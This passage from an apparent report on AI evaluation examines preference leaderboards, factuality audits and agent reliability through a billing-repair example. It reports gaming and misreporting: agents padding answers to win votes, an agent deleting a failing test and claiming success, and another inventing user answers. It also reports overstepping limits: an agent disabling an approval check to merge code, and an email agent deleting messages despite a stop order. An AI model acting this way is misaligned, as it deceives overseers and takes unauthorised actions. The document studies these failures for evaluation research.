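The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These figures overstate the effect of length itself, because the models that people preferred also tended to write more. The style-control fit tries to separate the two. Its estimates, converted to Arena points per standard deviation, differ noticeably from those that LMSYS published and between the two rounds of voting:

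| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 | 68 |
| Lists | 5 | 51 | 39 |
| Headers | 4 | −1 | 20 |
| Bold text | 3 | 39 | −1 |

The estimates are rough because there were so few votes. The 95% interval for length in the first round ran from −6 to 64 points. Length, lists and bold text also tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

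Style control removed NVIDIA Instruct's lead. Without it, NVIDIA Instruct had 1,182 points and the model that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had trained had 1,161. After the adjustment, they had 1,094 and 1,095. In the second round, NVIDIA Instruct led the Astra-trained model by 93 points before the adjustment, and the two were again level afterwards. NVIDIA Instruct also won a late set of direct battles between them 39 to 18, with eight undecided. People clearly preferred NVIDIA's model, but whether it was better depends on whether its extra text and formatting were useful. Even after the adjustment, models with longer typical answers tended to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Either the better models wrote more or the adjustment was incomplete.

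Huang and colleagues compared the ratings with 12 capability benchmarks. On each benchmark, they measured how far a model's score had moved from the base model's towards NVIDIA Instruct's, and they took the median as the model's progress. Models that had made more progress usually had higher unadjusted ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

Agreement with the ratings varied widely between tests. The correlation was highest, at 0.95, for WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates chat answers. This may partly reflect a shared preference for length, since LLM judges also give higher ratings to long answers. Scores in competition mathematics did not follow the ratings, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30 for two contests. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 solved 66.7% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, while none of the other nine exceeded 20%. Voters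 ranked it eighth, partly because in 8.6% of its answers the hidden reasoning used up the allowed length and the site had to force a final answer.

Formatting also affected benchmark scores. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, requires each answer to end with a line in a fixed format. One model omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. A person might still have found many of those answers usable.

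### What changed after training on votes

In the second round, each agent received the 213 to 276 battles its own model had played, including the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. In new votes, adjusted for style, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct. The median gain was 28 points. On the benchmarks, the median gain was only 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct.

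Changes in ratings and changes in benchmark progress were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points but only 4 percentage points of benchmark progress, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. A fifth of its earlier answers had been shorter than 150 characters, so voters probably got more content as well as more words. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points but lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress, largely because it stopped writing the final line that GPQA's scoring program reads. It also became far more compliant with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, which measures this, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

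Some agents' records show that they deliberately trained their models to write longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on the votes and rewrote its model's instructions and training examples to produce longer answers. Another selected training material with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone. But agents also used the votes to find real faults, such as incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points without writing longer answers, and the model trained by Astra kept its place with much shorter ones.

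Ten models are too few for precise conclusions, because a correlation among so few must exceed about 0.65 in size to be distinguishable from chance. The approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.73, and from about −0.7 to 0.5 for the correlation of −0.19. These data therefore don't rule out a moderate link between gains in votes and gains in ability. The second round also gave the agents extra training time and drew new voters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

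Voters in RSI Arena judged only chat answers of at most 2,048 tokens. They never saw the agents' long-horizon work, which was six days of planning, debugging and training. RSI Arena therefore provides evidence about votes on chat models, and only indirect evidence about votes on agents. The indirect lesson is that a developer who trains on votes can gain many points without a matching gain in tested ability.

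### When presentation is part of the work

Arena's leaders defend tuning models for voters. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". People use a chat answer by reading it, so a correct explanation they can't follow is of little use, and a model that explains clearly deserves the votes it gets for doing so. On this view, style control removes part of what makes a model good, and the unadjusted ranking is more accurate.

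For delegated work, the argument holds when a person has to read what the agent wrote to use it. Sometimes the document is the result, as with a market report or a briefing, although its tables and figures help only if they are accurate. In other cases, someone has to approve the work. Before the billing repair goes live, the engineer needs to know which function the agent changed, which tests it ran and which refunds are waiting for a decision. A short list under clear headings can save time and make a missing test easier to notice.

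The argument is much weaker when the end state is separate from the text. The corrected function charges customers the same amount whether the agent's closing message is two lines or two pages long. Longer reports also take more time to read, which is a drawback for someone supervising several agents. An answer that people like can fail completely when another program receives it, as the MiniMax-trained model's answers did on GPQA.

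Even when someone reads the report, its clarity only helps if the report is true. A fair comparison of agents could therefore check the billing code first, then ask engineers which of the working repairs came with the more useful report.

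## Convincing answers that voters cannot check

The engineer with the billing fault asks two chatbots why the software charges some customers twice. One attributes the fault to the function that calculates part-month fees, and the other to a second payment request after a timeout. Both explanations are plausible and take a minute to read, but finding out which is right means reproducing the fault on a test account, which could take an hour. The engineer only wants the right answer but may well vote without knowing which one it is.

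Style control can't correct a vote for a convincing answer the voter couldn't check, because length and layout may not have influenced the vote. The voter tried to reward correctness but lacked the evidence to judge it.

### How missed errors shrink a lead

A simple voting model shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose a fraction a of model A's answers and a fraction b of model B's contain a serious error, and a voter notices an error with probability d. A voter who notices an error in only one answer votes for the other, and otherwise chooses at random.

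The voter then notices an error only in B's answer with probability db(1 − da), and only in A's with probability da(1 − db). A's advantage is half the difference between these, and the products cancel:

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + d(b − a)/2

The more accurate model's lead is therefore proportional to d. The table shows the result when A is wrong 10% of the time and B 30%. The number of votes needed follows Lee's rule. The last column differs only in assuming that voters who can't tell the answers apart on accuracy pick B's 55% of the time, because B sounds more convincing.

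| Detection probability d | A's share of votes | A's lead in Arena points | Decisive votes needed | A's share if B sounds better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70 | 260 | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 35 | 1,050 | 50.9% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 7 | 26,300 | 46.2% |

A wins only 60% of battles even with a perfect checker, because in two thirds of them both answers are right or both are wrong. When d is 0.1, A's threefold advantage in error rate gives it a lead of 7 rating points, which a leaderboard might easily not show. If B also sounds better, A loses whenever d is below about 0.42.

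### How often people notice an error

Estimating d requires pairs of answers whose errors are already known. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) made 100 such pairs in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had a model answer each factual question twice, in five or eight sentences, and then planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of the answers. In one pair, for example, the altered answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys instead of eight.

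Three people without special expertise compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and in the rest they chose the accurate answer 76.8% of the time. If people who missed the errors chose at random, d was 0.54. Counting the ties as missed errors lowers it to 0.44. In Jung and colleagues' mathematics battles, voters chose the only right answer 74% of the time, which gives a similar d of 0.48. The right answers there may also have been better in other ways, so the true figure could be lower.

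These were short answers about well-documented facts or problems with definite solutions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue explain many of the misses. They also cite earlier research in which an assertive tone distorted people's impression of how many factual errors an answer contained.

Tools can raise d considerably. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt picked the accurate answer in 63% of pairs, and in 81% when it could check individual facts on the web. A more detailed prompt reached 78% without web search, so only part of the improvement required outside evidence. The benefit was clearer on difficult programming problems, where one solution worked and the other, written by GPT-4, did not. Two LLM judges chose the working program only 31% and 38% of the time, worse than chance, possibly because they favored GPT-4's style. When they could run the code, they chose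 correctly 71% and 72% of the time.

### Citations that few people open

Links to sources should make checking cheaper. Whether they improve votes depends on people opening them, and on what people conclude when they don't.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied battles between chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the page cited for each claim and judged whether the page supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

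The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control does with length. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as in style control, an answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind would win about 57% of the votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Irrelevant citations often came from pages on a related subject or accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source, so a reader would have had to open the page to notice the mismatch.

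Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Models that search more thoroughly may write better answers and also cite more pages, relevant or not. Voters also distinguished between sources. They tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, apparently because its articles were too broad or too old for questions about current events.

A randomised experiment makes it more plausible that citations cause people to trust an answer more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer came with no links, one link or five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants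 trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

Participants hovered over a link to see its address for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they did this with random links, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, close to the 7.73 for answers without links. Glancing at the address may have been enough to remove the undeserved trust, though people who looked may have been more suspicious from the start. Participants rated answers rather than choosing between two, so the experiment doesn't show how many votes a false citation would win.

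### Arena's factuality audit

In July 2026, Arena began checking facts itself. Arena said it did this because people increasingly ask models about unfamiliar subjects and because models are becoming better than people at checking facts.

The audit starts with a random sample of battles. A program splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the US president's age or the default setting of a function in a programming library, but not an opinion on the president's performance. Several search agents then look for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

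Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a "soft" win, a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain win or loss. With t_A and t_B for the two averages, the result for A is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

where T controls how strongly a difference counts. Arena sets T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 0.95 would get 0.82 of a win against one averaging 0.80.

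An answer without checkable claims can't be shown to be false, so battles that include one need special rules. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts.

Finally, Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality results together. It minimises

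(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

plus a small penalty for extreme scores. Each L measures how badly the scores fit one kind of result, and w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. With only two models, and each L averaged over its battles, the fitted win probability is simply the weighted average. A model with 52% of the votes would then lose its lead if its share of the factuality results fell below 44%. A model with 60% of the votes would keep its lead until that share dropped below 20%. The default weight can therefore reorder close rivals easily, while a model that voters strongly prefer can afford many more errors.

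By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from some 130,000 text battles and the rest from 40,000 search battles. In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer made a checkable claim. The search agents judged 87% of the claims from text battles and 89% of those from search battles to be true.

Answers on the text leaderboard contained five checkable claims on average. If each claim had an independent 87% chance of being true, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that figure, but voters must still see false claims often.

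Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Giving factuality more weight lowered the scores of most of the models voters liked best. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models mostly rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but Arena found steady improvement in factuality only at OpenAI.

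When two measures are almost unrelated, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other, so most of them should fall when the second measure counts for more. Their fall doesn't show that pleasing voters makes a model less accurate. The weak correlation doesn't show that voters ignore facts, either. A low d would produce it, but so would small differences in accuracy between models, or voters who reasonably prefer a full answer with a minor slip to a cautious one with little in it. To tell these explanations apart, Arena would need to report how often voters chose the more accurate answer when the two answers clearly differed in accuracy.

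Arena launched the adjustment as an optional view that visitors have to switch on in the leaderboard's filters. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful. A long answer that is 90% true can help more than a short one without errors, so Arena doesn't rank on factuality alone.

The audit also covers only claims that someone can check on the web. Arena's example of a falsehood outside its scope is a model reporting that it passed tests it never ran. Since October 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a separate index has tracked agents that claim unfinished work is complete.

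### Models trained for approval

So far d has been the same for both models, but some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. Training could make them even harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people or a reward model rate highly, so a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models, both now obsolete. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on Arena's votes and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people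 in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

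| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, trained on judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But its programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator tried. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

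Later work has seriously weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage. The trained model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

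Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes, with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimising for user feedback can produce misleading models, and say this has already happened in products.

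Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, saying they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Many voters fit that description. But the original paper had presented its training as a standard setup without mentioning these limits, and a developer who gives a model enough information should expect a better result.

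The criticism concerns how the models came to mislead, and it leaves the evaluators' mistakes in place. People with the same time and incentives caught 53% of one model's wrong answers on the reading task and only 30% of another's. In the detection model, each competitor therefore needs its own d, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (d_B × b − d_A × a)/2

If model A is wrong 20% of the time and voters catch 53% of its errors, while model B is wrong 30% of the time and voters catch 30% of its errors, B wins 50.8% of the votes. The less accurate model wins narrowly, even though voters never prefer its style.

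*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent evidence of a link between approval training and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Vague wording, unverified claims, empty rhetoric and selectively true statements became more common in a test based on selling products. The study measured how often such language appeared, but not how often people accepted a wrong answer. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is stronger evidence that user approval can mislead a developer in practice.

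### More claims, more persuasion

Checking also gets harder as an answer makes more claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models were instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

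Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy tested. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points relative to a control group, while simply telling the model to be persuasive moved it by 8.3 points. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% rated more true than false, but they tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions predicted to persuade most, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

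The number of claims a model made mattered for persuasion, and accuracy fell as models made more of them. The false claims themselves did not seem to cause the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. On a leaderboard, this would mean that voters reward more detailed answers without penalising the errors that come with the detail.

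This remains an analogy, because the experiments measured political attitudes. The models' task was to change people's minds, and participants judged a policy rather than choosing the better of two answers. An Arena voter can compare two answers, which may expose a false claim when they disagree. But if both answers make many claims, the voter has twice as many to check.

### Which mistakes cancel

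People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to judge whether a response is true. Voting can still be defended on the grounds that users know their own needs. Miroyan and colleagues make this point about *Search Arena*, where the voter also wrote the prompt and may be the only one who knows its purpose. When three experts judged 100 of the battles, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement probably came from experts who misunderstood what the user wanted.

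*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Some voters do know the subject, though, and one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Most of the conversations concerned recommendations, feelings or general questions, where missed factual errors matter less.

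A minority of experts can correct a ranking if everyone else's mistakes are random. Suppose 20% of voters can tell which of two answers is right, and the other 80% choose at random. The right answer gets 60% of the votes, because the random votes split evenly. With 10,000 votes, it's practically certain to win.

Suppose the other 80% share a misconception that leads 65% of them to the wrong answer. The right answer's share of the vote then falls to 48%. It would still win about three times in ten with 100 voters, but almost never with 10,000. Experts would have to make up more than 23% of voters for the right answer to get a majority.

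Research on crowdsourced fact-checking has found both random and systematic mistakes. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), paid workers judged statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Most errors in the later batches came from people who answered at random, and a larger crowd would average these out. In the earlier batches, the errors that didn't come from random answering seemed to depend on the statement, and people consistently misjudged some statements more than others.

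Usually only one person votes on each pair of answers on Arena, so voters' mistakes have to cancel out across prompts. This happens if voters miss the same share of every model's errors, although the gaps between scores still shrink. The mistakes won't cancel out if one model's errors are consistently harder to notice. The basic Bradley–Terry fit also gives an expert's vote the same weight as anyone else's, so a few hundred people who recognise a bad billing diagnosis can't outvote thousands who find it convincing.

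## What a vote on a chat answer leaves out of multi-step work

An error in a chat answer is on the screen, even if the voter misses it. When the engineer gives the billing fault to an agent, much of what decides the result happens out of sight, over many steps, and some of it has no effect until days later. A chat battle doesn't test these parts of the job, however carefully people vote.

### What the billing repair requires

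The agent needs a plan, and a voter can judge whether a plan in a chat answer looks sensible. But the answer doesn't show whether the model would change the plan when the payment log contradicts it.

Tool use means choosing a command, writing it exactly and reading the output correctly. A chatbot that suggests a database query with a misspelt column name may still win the vote, because the voter probably won't run the query. An agent that runs it gets an error message. A query that runs but leaves out cancelled accounts is worse, because the agent gets an incomplete list of refunds without any warning.

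The agent also has to recover when something goes wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found that most agents handle technical faults well, with little difference between models. Models differed much more in how they reacted to superficial changes in the wording of a task. An agent that misreads the billing code probably has a harder time noticing its mistake than one whose test crashes, because no error message points it out. A single battle reveals little about how an agent recovers from either problem, or about its sensitivity to wording, since the visitor normally phrases the request only once.

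Suppose the engineer tells the agent not to send any refund without approval. In a chat, that instruction is a few lines above the answer, but in a long run, thousands of lines of code and logs may come between it and the moment it matters. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may shorten or drop older material, including the instruction.

This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that Yue told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The agent had followed these instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's much larger real inbox it started deleting emails and continued when Yue told it to stop.

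Agents also have difficulty with long instructions. In the HANDBOOK.md test, they must follow a 100-page company handbook as they work. The best score listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* was 52.3%, by Claude Opus 5.5.

A good agent stops at the right point. If it stops once the new code passes its tests, the customers don't get their refunds. If it goes on to reorganise the tax calculation after the repair, the engineer has to review changes that nobody requested. A chatbot without tools can give bad advice but can't act on it, whereas an agent can take actions its user didn't authorise. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs.

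Finally, the company pays for every step. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking based on live agent sessions, with 1,487 points. Its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour. GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort scored 1,190, with a median cost of $0.22. Paying $33 to fix one difficult billing fault is cheap compared with paying an engineer for a day. But 1,000 routine fixes at the median cost would cost about $33,000 with Fable and $220 with Terra.

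The effort setting also affects cost, time and score. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 had a median cost of $8.60 and a median time of 26 minutes. At high effort, it cost $4.71, took 9 minutes and scored 65 points lower. Arena (2026) found that some models with lower list prices were more expensive in practice, because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

### How errors compound

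Suppose one model gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9% right. If a task has n dependent steps, and a single uncorrected error ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability

p^n

For 100 steps, this gives 37% for the 99% model and 90% for the 99.9% model.

Votes on single steps would hardly detect the difference between the two models. Even if voters notice every error, the formula for missed errors gives the 99.9% model only

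1/2 + (0.01 − 0.001)/2 = 50.45%

of the votes, a lead of about 3 Arena points. Lee's rule, which aims for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, requires about 130,000 decisive votes. With 47,000 votes, the 95% margin of error would equal the lead, so the chance of detecting it would be only about one in two.

The comparison is much easier if people vote on complete runs and know which ones succeeded. The table uses the same voting formula, with each run counted as one success or failure:

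| Dependent steps | 99% model succeeds | 99.9% model succeeds | Better model's share of votes | Lead in Arena points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 50.5% | 3 | 130,000 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 54.3% | 30 | 1,430 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 76.9% | 209 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 134 | 78 |

The lead shrinks again at 1,000 steps because both models usually fail, and voters then choose at random. So a task can be too long, as well as too short, to distinguish two models efficiently.

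Real chat votes depend on more than errors. If the more reliable model also explains things better or knows more, its lead in chat would exceed 3 points, but that lead would still be a poor guide to how often each model completes the long task.

### When agents recover or errors cluster

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, which is too pessimistic. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent notices and fully repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the probability of completing the task becomes

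(1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it succeeds 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, the same rate as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none.

An agent that makes more mistakes can still complete more tasks if it repairs them. On 100-step tasks, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs 95% of its mistakes completes about 95% of the tasks, which is more than an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right but repairs none of its mistakes. Votes on single steps would favour the second agent, and collecting more votes would only make that result more certain.

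The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a model may handle one company's billing code easily and misunderstand another's throughout. Suppose it makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of the 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts. Someone who knows only the average error rate can't tell these cases apart.

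The percentages are therefore illustrative. In real work, many steps can also fail without harm, as when an agent opens the wrong file and then the right one. But single-step accuracy is not enough to predict the result, which also depends on how often the agent recovers from errors and how those errors are distributed.

### What real agent sessions look like

Arena's Agent Mode, where visitors give agents work, produces much longer records than the brief chats in the founders' data. Before launching its agent leaderboard in June 2026, Arena examined one week of Agent Mode use, with 128,244 sessions and 160,480 tasks.

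Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. The agents used a tool in 75.6% of sessions, ran commands in 41.1% and searched the web in 27.1%. Over the week, they issued about 936,000 commands, wrote to files about 550,000 times and produced 40.3 million lines of code, or roughly 1,000 lines per coding session. An engineer can't check 1,000 lines of code in the minute it takes to read a 200-word answer.

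In about 32% of recent sessions, the model's input in the final turn was at least 128,000 tokens, and in 8% it was at least a million. At the chat data's ratio of words to tokens, 128,000 tokens is about 95,000 words, the length of a novel. Much of this input may be files and command output that the user never reads, but the agent has to find the relevant instruction or fact in it.

Most sessions were still far shorter than the 100-step example. If every tool call were a dependent step, the 99% model would complete 16.5 calls successfully 85% of the time, and the 99.9% model would do so 98% of the time. More than 3,400 sessions, under 3% of the week's total, had very long chains of tool calls, even after Arena excluded agents stuck in loops. Slightly over half of these long sessions involved coding or debugging, and 39% involved creating files and other documents.

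Writing code was the largest category of tasks, at 17.5%, and debugging, which includes work like the billing repair, made up 8.9%. Research, planning, images and documents were also common.

In most opening messages, users handed over a whole job instead of asking for advice. But after the first response, they took back control far more often than they gave the agent more freedom. The calculation above leaves out their corrections, which are another form of recovery. A user who spots a mistake early can save a run that would otherwise have failed, if the agent acts on the correction.

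An agent also has to resist mistaken corrections. Arena observed that agents sometimes pushed back against users but rarely maintained their objections. If an engineer wrongly blames the payment provider, the agent might object firmly at first and then make the change anyway. A vote on the agent's first reply would reflect only the objection.

### Actions that the final message hides

An agent's closing message may not match what it did, and a user who reads only the message can't tell.

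*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for mismatches in 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work. It then reported that it had converted the tests, with a tick beside the claim.

Another agent asked its user sixteen questions through a faulty tool and received only empty replies. It invented all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. A third agent needed a colleague's approval before its code could go live. It switched off the approval requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on, but told the user only that the checks had passed and that it was merging.

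The study used Claude Opus 5 as an LLM judge to find such cases. The judge listed the agent's claims about its work and searched the session record for evidence of each. It flagged claims that the evidence contradicted and reports of checks that the agent had never run. It also looked for agents that weakened a review of their own work without permission. A second model then argued against every finding the judge had called severe.

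In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overstatement of success and 1.9% contained a severe case of weakened review. These figures count only behaviour that was blatant or had serious consequences. The figures also depend on an LLM judge's reading of the record, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The results can't be used to rank the models, because each one worked on a different set of sessions.

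At a rate of 1.8%, a company that delegates work every day would have about a 60% chance of at least one severe overstatement in 50 sessions, if cases occurred independently. Votes would barely reflect differences in this rate between models. If one model made severe overstatements in 1% of sessions and another in 3%, and voters caught every case but otherwise chose at random, the first model would lead by only 7 Arena points. Users who don't read the record would catch far fewer cases.

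This also happens outside coding. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes trying to make them fail. In several cases, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. The study describes selected cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### The Arena Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena says the index tracks three types of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

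Deleting files without permission is an unauthorised action. The agent with the faulty question tool credited a user with decisions the user never made, which would be a clear case of false attribution. Deceptive completion resembles what Arena called "bluffing" in June, where an agent presents unfinished work as complete when it could have pointed out what was missing. Bluffing was rarer than openly leaving something undone. When a request had several explicit parts, agents usually covered them all, and when they fell short, they typically left one part incomplete.

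To detect these failures, an evaluator has to compare the agent's messages with its actions and the user's instructions. The session record contains all three, but a chat battle has no such record, so even an expert voter couldn't make the comparison.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models still deleted files without permission.

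If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. That is enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point, assuming the evaluator classifies every session correctly. The index could distinguish a model that fails in 2% of sessions from one that fails in 3%, but not from one that fails in 2.3%.

A model that ranks high on this index may rank lower for coding. On the Coding Index of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came second, but GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort came thirteenth and Grok 4.7 was outside the top fifteen. Part of the difference is due to newer models that had joined by then. But an agent can be honest about its work without being the best at it, and the billing company needs an agent that is both honest and skilled.

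### Faults that appear after the vote

Even an engineer who reads the whole record may approve a repair that causes trouble later. Suppose the agent stops the double charges by ignoring any second payment from the same customer within 24 hours. The tests pass and the complaints stop. A week later, a customer buys two licences on the same day and pays for only one. At the end of the month, the company's accounts don't balance, and the accountant who investigates may not know that an agent changed the billing code.

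The formula for missed errors implies that immediate votes reflect very few of these faults. Suppose hidden faults appear at a steady rate, after a week on average, and people vote one hour after the repair. Only about 0.6% of the faults will have appeared when they vote. If model A leaves a hidden fault in 10% of its repairs and model B in 30%, A's lead would be about 0.4 Arena points. Detecting it would take roughly 7.5 million decisive votes, equal to most of the votes on Arena's entire text leaderboard.

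This assumes that voters learn of a fault only from its consequences. An experienced engineer might immediately see that the 24-hour rule is dangerous, which would raise the detection rate considerably. But people often delegate a repair because they don't have time to study the code or don't know it well enough to foresee the repair's effects.

Users also take the agent's work away from the platform where they judge it. In the week Arena examined, they downloaded files from Agent Mode more than 50,000 times. If a downloaded program fails a month later, the user may never return to report it, and the failure may affect a colleague or customer who never saw the agent's answer. Finding these failures requires following the work after delivery, just as trials of developer productivity track how long tasks take.

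Immediate votes can also favour the repair that causes more trouble later. One agent might add the 24-hour rule in five minutes, while another spends forty minutes finding and fixing the reason the software sends two payment requests. Both repairs stop the double charges that day, so an engineer who votes that afternoon has good reason to prefer the faster one.

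## Side-by-side votes on complete agent runs

A platform can have people vote on complete agent runs instead of chatbot answers. In the double-charge example, the engineer gives the same fault to two agents, lets both finish and picks the better repair without knowing which model made it. The vote then reflects planning, tool use and recovery from errors, at least where they affect what the engineer can see.

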